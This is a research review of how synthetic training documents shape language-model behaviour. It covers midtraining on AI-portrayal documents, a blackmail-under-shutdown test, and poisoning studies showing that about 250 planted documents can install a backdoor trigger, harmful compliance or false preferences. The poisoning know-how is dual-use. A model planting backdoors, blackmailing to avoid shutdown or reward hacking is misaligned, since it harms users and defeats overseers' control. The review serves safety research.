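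The initial gap could come from the format of the documents or from the amount of training text. Both sets had about 2,500 examples, but the documents were much longer. The model also learned to predict every token of the documents, but in the conversations it learned to predict only the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. It therefore trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion from the documents and 0.19 million from the conversations, a ratio of 27 to 1. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

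The gap closed because one model's score fell while the other's rose. The model trained on questions and answers gained 11 points from later training that had nothing to do with animals, so ANIMA must partly measure how fully a model answers questions. Measuring how much the documents still contributed at the end would require the score of a model that had the same later training but no text about animals.

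A better-founded result comes from a control model trained on synthetic documents about urban density, which the researchers produced in the same way. It scored 44.8% on ANIMA, while the model trained on animal documents scored 55.7%. This gap of 11 points is much smaller than the 36 points in the table, but a general effect of machine-written prose cannot explain it. The animal documents also raised scores on 15 questions about compassion towards people and related attitudes, although they never discuss human welfare. That gain remained after later training.

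Documents that attributed compassion to AI systems had a larger effect than documents that only praised concern for animals, with 5,400 documents in each set. One would expect this if a model draws mainly on text about characters like the one it is playing.

Which model wrote the documents made nearly as much difference as their subject. With the same templates, documents by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also marked the answers, and it may have favoured a style that the trained model had picked up from its documents. Each of these conditions had only one training run.

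The researchers contrast this loss with the persistence that Tice and colleagues reported. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant. That cannot be the full explanation, because supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced the scores when they started from the base model in their comparison of documents with and without AI systems. The loss may also be due to the small number of documents, or to their use of a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

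### Anthropic's constitution and stories

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic made a fairer comparison between documents and conversations in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. They also converted each set of documents into conversations in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same information. The documents taught facts about the constitution better, but their advantage was much less clear on open-ended questions about the model's values. Format therefore seems to matter more for what a model knows than for how it tends to behave, which is another reason to doubt that format produced the 36-point gap in the animal study.

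The main behavioural test is a scenario in which a model that is about to be shut down discovers that the person responsible is having an affair. More than 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the corpus reached 350 million tokens. However, the content of the corpus changed somewhat along with its size, because the smaller corpora were not random samples of the larger ones.

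Fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution also significantly reduced misaligned behaviour on their own, even though they totalled only 14 million tokens and were not written to resemble the tests. In another experiment, adding 12,000 stories (about 30 million tokens) to other documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

This result seems to conflict with the weak effect of Tice and colleagues' rewritten novels. Anthropic's stories may contain more relevant description than the novels, because many of the 12,000 narrate how the AI reasons and handles difficult conversations. A more capable model may also learn more from them. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

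The results are closer to OpenAI's than they first appear. Both companies used versions of the same blackmail scenario, the only chat test on which OpenAI found an advantage for aligned documents. Even on that test, OpenAI's model trained on misaligned documents did no worse than the baseline. Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on the 14 million tokens of stories with one that had skipped this stage, so salience could also account for part of their improvement.

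The later training also differed. The benefit of Anthropic's documents persisted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's reinforcement learning did not target it. The effect of such documents may last longer when later training rewards the behaviour they describe.

### Reasons, examples and amounts

The effect of a set of training text is hard to predict from its number of tokens. In an experiment with conversations instead of documents, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 30 million tokens in which an assistant declines to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. The model's misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's replies also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of the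 scenarios resembling the tests.

Worked examples seem to matter more for unfamiliar rules. Baines and colleagues tested this with their invented charter for assigning crews. They midtrained a 12-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens, then fine-tuned it on examples in which the charter and profit agreed. With their usual documents, about half of which work through particular cases, the model followed the charter in 65% of conflicts, compared with 22% for the control. With the same amount of text but no worked cases, it did so in only 37%. Reasons may be enough to make a model apply what it already knows about why blackmail is wrong, but it has no such background for a tie-break based on how often a crew's turn has been deferred.

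Developers hope that midtraining a model on its whole specification, the document in which they set out how it should behave, will let post-training demonstrate only part of it. Baines and colleagues credit earlier work by Chloe Li and others with showing that such midtraining can shape how a model generalises. In their own test, they fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining on the full charter raised adherence to the other two rules from 19% to 53% in a model of about 110 billion parameters, but only from 26% to 37% in one of 27 billion.

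Models can also learn unintended habits from documents. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that midtraining Gemini 3 Flash on descriptions of its desired traits improved behaviour on most tests but not all, and that models could list the traits before they reliably showed them. The chat data for a later stage included examples of asking the user for clarification. Each looked reasonable, but the model trained on them asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers then removed every conversation that opened by validating the user's emotions, which was more than 20% of the data. After retraining, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%, and the model was no more or less likely to confirm a user's delusions.

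Baines and colleagues varied the amount of text most widely, from 1 million to 1 billion midtraining tokens. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the documents had no effect at any amount tested. With 1, 5 and 50 million tokens, the model followed the charter in 11% to 12% of conflicts, about the same as the controls. In larger models, more text generally made the trained motive stronger, but the increase was small for such a wide range. More text also gave most of these models little or no protection against the 164 contrary examples in fine-tuning.

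## Planting a fixed number of documents

The smallest additions Tice and colleagues made contained nearly 700,000 documents. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in training data, has found that a few hundred documents can be enough to teach a model a much simpler behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this effect depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus.

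They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

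The planted documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In this case, the models learned to write gibberish after a rare string. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the cue, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when the tokens are improbable. An increase of more than 50 after the cue meant the text had visibly broken down.

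With 250 planted documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size. The backdoor did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

This result is hard to reconcile with an effect that depends on the documents' share of the corpus. The 13-billion-parameter model read almost 22 times as much text as the 600-million-parameter model. If 100 documents were too few for the smaller model, the larger one should have needed more than 2,100, but 250 were enough. Because the researchers tried only three amounts, they cannot rule out that the number needed more than doubled between the smallest and largest models.

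The main comparison changes model size along with corpus size. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The extra runs make this less of a concern, since a fourfold change in the amount of clean text made little difference to models of the same size.

### Ratio and order

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on a single model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, so model size could not affect the comparison. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a cue. The planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new training text, depending on the run. Across this range, models that had seen the same number of planted examples switched language about equally often.

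The arrangement of the planted examples mattered somewhat. A model trains on batches, groups of examples that it processes together before each parameter update. When the researchers put more planted examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on planted text, however many planted examples each update includes.

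Later training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had distributed the planted examples, but they tested only three arrangements and found no clear pattern. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open assistant model, to comply with harmful requests only when a cue was present. For a given number of planted examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate. But the added examples were harmless instructions. Among the harmful requests, the researchers always included one refusal without the cue for every planted example, so that ratio stayed the same as the dataset grew.

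### What the cue changes

If the diffuse-prior account covers every behaviour a model learns, these results refute two of its strictest predictions, because a few hundred documents were decisive and their effect did not shrink as the corpus grew.

A defender can reply that the relevant share is the one within the context, and that clean text almost never contains the cue. Suppose that k planted documents show a behaviour in some context, and that a fraction c of the N clean documents contain the same context without the behaviour. The planted documents then make up

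k / (k + cN)

of the evidence about what follows that context. If c is zero, this is 100% for any N. For a more common context, the size of the corpus matters a great deal. If one clean document in 10,000 contains the context and documents average 1,000 tokens, 250 planted documents are 17% of the evidence in a corpus of 12 billion tokens but only 1% in a corpus of 260 billion.

This reply is good, but it means that when the context is a single rare string, the result can't distinguish the diffuse-prior account from the few-documents account, because the planted documents are both a small, decisive set and nearly all the relevant text. The reply also doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not, since either number would make up nearly all the evidence. That threshold seems to reflect how many examples a model needs to learn a simple rule that no other text contradicts.

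Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean text during fine-tuning can even strengthen a cued behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asks for a bird species and gets an obsolete name from a book published in 1838. When they then asked unrelated questions with the same user name in the prompt, the model answered in a 19th-century style 8% of the time. This rose to 72% when they added 20,000 training examples in which other users got bird names still in use today. The model rarely answered that way for other user names.

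They explain this with a simple regression. Let the strength of the old-fashioned style be

a · (bird question) + b · (user name)

where each term in brackets is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is not. The planted examples always contain both features, so they establish only that a + b = 1. A model that attributes the style mostly to the bird questions will not show it on other topics. The clean examples contain bird questions without the name and without the style, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1.

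The clean examples did not make up for having too few planted ones. In a second model, 100 planted examples produced the style only 8% of the time, compared with 77% for 600 in a training set of the same total size. Clarke and colleagues also tested examples of reward hacking paired with a system prompt asking for it. Mixing in ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of broader misbehaviour from 7% to 16% under the prompt asking for reward hacking, but left it about the same under the ordinary prompt.

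This was fine-tuning, and the clean data had the strongest effect only when it closely resembled the planted data. Unrelated instructions weakened the learned trait. Still, a large pretraining corpus contains plenty of text that resembles the planted documents but lacks the cue, which may help explain why enlarging the corpus did so little to weaken the backdoor.

Some cued behaviours may need more than a few hundred planted documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. With 2,500 planted documents, it appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts. The share was 20% when planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus. Each result comes from one run.

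### Preferences without a cue

A trait such as toxicity doesn't depend on a rare string to trigger it. The closest equivalent in poisoning research is a planted preference or false belief that should appear whenever its subject comes up. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) included this as one of four conditions in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted text.

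For the preferences, they wrote conversations about 50 pairs of competing products, in which the assistant always favours the same product in each pair, such as HP printers over Epson. For the beliefs, they used 50 factual comparisons and had the assistant give the wrong answer, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They tested the models on new questions about the same pairs and counted how often a model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the opposite answer.

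After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. Two of the three cued behaviours also survived, but the third, complying with harmful requests after a cue, did not.

These results show that planted text can shift uncued preferences, but not that a small number of documents is enough. The 0.1% share is 100 million tokens, or about a million conversations if they averaged 100 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller shares only for a gibberish backdoor, which worked at 0.001%. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so they tested the preference condition with only one number of documents and one share.

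Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, varied the share of planted text for three of these product pairs. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. Each model's planted text covered one pair and was based on 40 short exchanges. The score is how often the model preferred the planted answer on 20 new questions, averaged over the three pairs.

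At a share of 0.001%, the planted text raised the score by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The larger model also saw 20 times as many planted tokens. Because the corpora grew with the models, one can find pairs of models that saw similar numbers of planted tokens at shares ten times apart:

| Planted tokens | Higher share | Rise in score | Lower share | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
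| About 0.3M | 65M model, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709M model, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 0.5M to 0.6M | 150M model, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3B model, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 2.6M to 2.8M | 65M model, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709M model, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 5.2M to 6.0M | 150M model, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3B model, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

The number of planted tokens predicts the shift better than their share does. But the last two rows are weak evidence, because the effect levels off at about 20 points in all the models. In every row, the model with the lower share is also much larger, and its greater efficiency could hide a real effect of dilution. Graf and colleagues did not vary the corpus at a fixed model size. Each score is based on 60 test questions, so differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

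Most of the shift disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, especially in the larger models. At a share of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The preferences lasted better in the study by Zhang and colleagues, even though their models saw only one or two million planted tokens per comparison and the largest model here saw 52 million about a single pair. The two teams used different post-training data, which is a more likely reason for the difference than the amount of planted text.

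Preferences of this kind are at least partly cued, because a question that names both Boeing and Airbus sets a narrow context. Ordinary text comparing the two is scarce, so the planted text may have dominated that context in every corpus. A fixed number of documents would then work for the same reason it works with a rare string.

The result is likely to differ when other text contradicts the planted text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) further pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on true and false statements of the same 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were.

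If these facts had the average number of versions in the dataset, even the 10% condition included about 3,600 false statements. That is far more than the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor, but the training data here also contained nine times as many true statements. The models had also learned many of the facts correctly in their original training. However, every condition used the same total amount of text, so the number of false statements rose along with their share. The averages rose steadily with the share of false statements, but individual answers often changed abruptly during training after long periods with no change.

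### Broad traits

There is good evidence that the number of planted documents needed to teach a model a simple cued behaviour stays nearly constant up to 13 billion parameters. This evidence covers two behaviours in pretraining and more than one kind of test. For broad traits, such as honesty or willingness to deceive, nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment that keeps the number of planted documents fixed while the clean corpus grows.

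One study measures an effect that is as broad as possible, the general quality of a model's predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much the perplexity of clean text rose compared with a matched clean model. The relative increase was roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

so the damage grew gradually with the dose. C and a both changed with the size of the model and the length of training, which means that share alone does not determine the damage. Worse predictions are also not a disposition, and within each comparison the number of corrupted tokens rose with their share.

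The formula for the planted share of the evidence gives a reason to expect broad traits to behave differently from backdoors. Ordinary text often shows people being honest or dishonest, so c is large for honesty, and a few hundred planted documents would have little weight. Their weight would also fall as the corpus grew.

But a broad trait could attach to a cue that is rare in the corpus yet nearly always present when the model is used. Developers often give an assistant a name and repeat it in the system prompt. If the corpus contains little about that name, a small number of documents about how the assistant behaves could make up most of the evidence about it. The 19th-century persona in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues also depended on a name, and it affected answers on many subjects. Tice and colleagues' stories about a virtuous entity relied on an invented name too, but there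 were nearly 29,000 of them, and nobody has tested whether a few hundred would have been enough.

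## What the shape of a dose curve can show

If every document about AI changes a model's behavior by a tiny amount, more documents should change it further, but not necessarily in equal steps. Ten thousand documents may have a larger effect in a corpus that has none of their kind than in one that already has a million, and a steady change may not show up in a test until it is large enough to alter an answer. A bend or jump in a dose curve is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a few documents matter most.

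### Laws for data mixtures

Developers have studied curves of this kind to decide how much code, web text and academic writing to train on. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of code and web text, with code making up between 25% and 75%. The loss on code followed

L(r) = c + k·exp(−t·r)

where r is the share of code, c is the part of the loss that stays whatever the mixture, and k and t are fitted constants. Each extra point of share removes the same proportion of the remaining loss above c, so it removes less and less in absolute terms. The curve bends although no code file is special.

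With more than two kinds of text, the exponent becomes a weighted sum of all the shares. Ye and colleagues fitted this version to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text, then used it to predict the losses for eight others. For code, the average error was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for guessing the middle of the range.

A good fit says little about the mechanism, however. Ye and colleagues point out that many formulas predict well, because shares lie between 0 and 1 and most predictions only fill gaps between known points. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, use a different formula:

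L = E + 1 / Σ Cᵢhᵢ^γᵢ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here hᵢ is the share of each kind of text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. They fitted the formula to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models of up to 7 billion. On C4, the predictions were off by 0.3%. In this version, a change in the shares has the same effect whatever the size of the corpus, as the diffuse-prior account predicts. A second version, which lets the effect vary with scale, fitted the small models better but predicted the large models' losses less accurately on several kinds of text.

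Trait studies usually change about 1% of the corpus or less, where these laws are least reliable. The mixtures that Shukor and colleagues used for fitting gave every kind of text at least 10%. An invented example shows how much this matters. The curves

1 / (3√r + 1 − r) and 0.323 + 0.252·exp(−2.92·r)

have the forms of the two laws, and they agree to within 0.3% at all five shares that Ye and colleagues tested in their two-part mixtures. But raising r from 0 to 1% lowers the first curve by 0.225 and the second by only 0.007, a thirtyfold difference. Nobody can work out the effect of a 1% addition from experiments with mixtures of 25% and more.

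### From log-odds to choices

The mixing laws predict loss, while the studies of AI portrayals count how often a model makes each choice. If a model picks an action with probability p, the log-odds of that action are log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the log-odds of the misaligned action start at 3 and fall by 1 with every billion tokens added.

| Added tokens | Log-odds | Misalignment rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
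| 0 | 3 | 95% | |
| 1B | 2 | 88% | −7 points |
| 2B | 1 | 73% | −15 |
| 3B | 0 | 50% | −23 |
| 4B | −1 | 27% | −23 |
| 5B | −2 | 12% | −15 |
| 6B | −3 | 5% | −7 |

Each billion tokens changes the model's log-odds by the same amount, but the rate follows an S-shaped curve. Someone who saw only the rates might conclude that the important documents were in the third and fourth billion.

The S can be much steeper than this. Multiple-choice tests usually record only which option is more probable, so the answer to a question flips as soon as its log-odds pass zero. If all the questions had the same log-odds, the score would fall from 100% to 0% at a single dose. The curve slopes only because the log-odds differ between questions. This may be why individual answers changed abruptly in Churina and colleagues' experiment on true and false facts, while the averages rose steadily.

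Two diffuse causes can also produce different curves. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents lowered the Article rate from 45% to 9%, a change of −2.1 in log-odds. The middle column of the next table shows the rates expected at smaller doses if the log-odds fall steadily with the dose. The last column shows the rates expected if the rate instead equals the share of bad conduct within 1.3 billion tokens of relevant text, the token count that matched the result at the full dose.

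| Aligned tokens added | Steady log-odds | Balance of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5B | 40% | 32% |
| 2.5B | 22% | 15% |
| 5B | 9% | 9% |

A smooth curve doesn't rule out the few-documents account either. Suppose only 1,000 of 7 million added documents have any effect. A random tenth would contain about 100 of the effective ones and a random half about 500, so the curve would look as gradual as if all 7 million contributed. The two cases would differ only in samples so small that some contain none of the effective documents.

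### Thresholds in learning facts

Some dose curves have a jump that no change of scale removes. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. They then gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted exact completions.

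For models of 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture, they repeated each run with three seeds (the random numbers that set a run's starting point):

| Biographies' share of training text | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
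| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

When a model with 410 million parameters was trained on data that included 1.28 million biographies, its accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up more than 30% of the data, and reached 80% when they made up 40%. The jump also appears in the loss, so it doesn't come from counting only exact answers. Longer training hardly helped. With biographies at 20% of the data, a smaller model's accuracy remained near zero even after 512 billion tokens, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

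Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces the total loss most per unit of storage. Suppose that biographies make up a share r of the text, that each fact appears with frequency p within them, and that the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α). A unit of capacity spent on biographies then lowers the total loss by r·p, and a unit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − r)·Aα·M^(−α−1). The biographies are worth storing only if

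r·p / (1 − r) > Aα·M^(−α−1)

Because the biographies are equally common, they all become worth storing at about the same share. The formula implies that larger models need a lower share. With the α of 0.28 that Gu and colleagues measured, doubling the capacity should cut the required frequency of a fact by a factor of about 2.4. In a test with biographies of unequal frequency, the required frequency fell with model size at nearly the predicted rate (an exponent of 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28).

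Removing some biographies from the training data can increase the number a model learns. With the full set of 1.28 million, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing, even when biographies made up as much as 30% of its training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random quarter of the biographies and repeated them more often, accuracy on the full set rose to 24%, so the model had learned nearly all of those that were kept. The share of biographies and the number of distinct ones therefore have separate effects, and an experiment that changes both at once can't show which caused the result.

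Competition for capacity can also produce a smooth curve, and Dai and Zheng (2026) use it in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* to explain the smooth mixing laws. They assume that each kind of text requires skills ranging from very common to very rare. Raising that text's share of the data then makes slightly rarer skills worth learning, whereas thousands of equally common facts would all become worth learning at once. Gu and colleagues likewise expect thresholds to be less visible in varied real text.

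### Would a propensity have a threshold?

Gu and colleagues found a threshold for facts and also for a simple calculation, the slope of a line between two points. Their explanation gives less reason to expect a threshold for a simple propensity. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million separate facts, while a tendency to insult people might take a model very little storage and help it predict text in many contexts. The same reasoning fits the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents but not with 100, at shares thousands of times lower than those of the biographies. A single rule takes little storage, so its threshold more likely depends on how many examples a model needs to learn it.

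Li and colleagues trained base models with 4chan posts, and the models' toxicity had clearly risen by a dose of 10%, with no sign of a threshold. But ordinary web text already contains some abuse, so any threshold could lie below where the series starts.

A complicated propensity might be different. The charter documents that Baines and colleagues wrote changed larger models, but no amount of them affected a model with 4 billion parameters. That resembles a threshold in model size, although a small model that failed to understand the charter would give the same result. Trials on small models could therefore be misleading for such traits. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) reports that *RegMix*, a method for choosing mixtures, assumes that the ranking of mixtures on a small model largely carries over to a larger one. If the small model is below the threshold,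 every mixture will score the same on it.

### How much two identical runs differ

A threshold or bend is visible only if it is larger than the variation between runs on the same data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their starting parameters and the order of the training text.

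Average accuracy was similar across runs, but the individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also went wrong, with sudden rises in loss during training and much lower scores afterwards. Scores for gender bias varied a lot from run to run, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias. That is a reason for caution about the pronoun experiment by Biderman and colleagues, which used one of the same tests on models from the same family.

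*PolyPythias* shows the spread in accuracy only in charts and stops at 410 million parameters. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, provide figures for ten models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens in the same order from a different starting point. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each condition has n runs, a difference between two conditions is unlikely to be chance (at the usual 5% level) if it exceeds

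1.96·σ·√(2/n)

The table applies this to three of their tests and to one invented value.

| Test | σ | Limit with one run each | Limit with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.41 points | 1.1 points | 0.7 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| COPA | 2.15 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Invented trait test | 5 | 13.9 | 8.0 |

An experiment can reliably detect an effect only if its true size is above the limit. With one run per condition, the effect must be about 4σ for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

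Nobody knows σ for the misalignment questions of Tice and colleagues, but it would have to be below 2.2 points for their 6-point rise from misaligned documents to be beyond chance. It would have to be below 5 points for the 14-point fall from filtering, and below 13 for the 36-point fall from aligned documents. The filtering experiment is the most worth repeating because the size of its effect is between the other two.

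More test questions would not solve this, because they reduce only the error from sampling questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning, results varied between runs by about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. In the pretraining runs of Madaan and colleagues, the variation between runs was smaller than the 95% confidence interval on every test, but they kept the order of the data fixed. They also found that the probability a model gives to an answer is a much less noisy measure than whether it picks that answer. Recorded probabilities also give the log-odds for a dose curve directly.

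### A crossed experiment

An experiment that could separate the accounts would independently vary the added documents' share of the tokens, the number of distinct documents, the size of the corpus, and the position of the documents in training. Two levels of each are enough for a start.

| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 0.1% | 1% |
| Distinct documents | 7,000, repeated as needed | No repeats |
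| Corpus size | 50B tokens | 500B tokens |
| Position | Throughout | Final tenth |

That makes 16 combinations. Each needs a model trained on aligned documents and a control trained on equally synthetic documents about something else. Both should use the same learning-rate schedule and at least three seeds. The test questions should come from other writers and be unrelated to the documents.

Documents of the length that Tice and colleagues used would give about 680,000 documents both at 1% of the smaller corpus and at 0.1% of the larger one. The experiment could therefore put the very same documents into both. The accounts make different predictions for this comparison and for some others:

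| Comparison | Diffuse-prior account | Few-documents account |
|---|---|---|
| The same 680,000 documents in 50B and in 500B tokens | Much smaller effect in the larger corpus | Similar effect in both |
| 0.1% of 50B and 0.1% of 500B tokens | Similar effect in both | At least as large in the larger corpus, which has ten times as many documents |
| Different random sets of 7,000 documents, same share and seed | No more variation than between seeds | Large effect from some sets, almost none from others |
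| Throughout and in the final tenth | Similar effect, in the simplest version | No clear prediction |

The comparison in the first row doesn't require choosing a context. The amount of text about AI grows in proportion to the size of a random web sample, so the added documents' share falls by nine tenths whether it is measured against all the text or only the text about AI. If the effects were as large as in the original study, both diffuse curves calculated above would give a difference of more than 20 points between the two corpora. However, a model trained for longer may learn more from each document, which could mask the dilution. The second row can check for this, because the share there stays the same while training gets longer.

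Random sets of 7,000 documents can show whether a few documents produce most of the effect. If 1,000 documents in a pool of 7 million produced all of it, a set would contain one of them on average, and 37% of sets would contain none. If a million documents contributed equally, nearly every set would contain between 900 and 1,100 of them. The effect could also depend on the number of documents but not on which ones are chosen. In that case, share is the wrong measure, even though no document matters more than another.

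Tice and colleagues' models each took roughly 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so a model of the same size trained on a tenth of the text should take about 2,000. The full design has 96 runs, half on the full corpus and half on the smaller one. It would take about 1.06 million hours, or 2.1 million dollars at an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour. Models that get their documents in the final tenth of training can share the training before that point, which reduces the total to about 640,000 hours.

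A smaller version could start with the comparisons in the first two rows. These need three combinations, each with a control and three seeds, and would take about 144,000 hours. Testing ten random sets of documents and ten seeds on the smaller corpus would add 40,000 hours. That test could detect variation between sets if its standard deviation were about 1.8 times that between seeds. Together, these experiments would use about as much compute as nine runs of the original kind.
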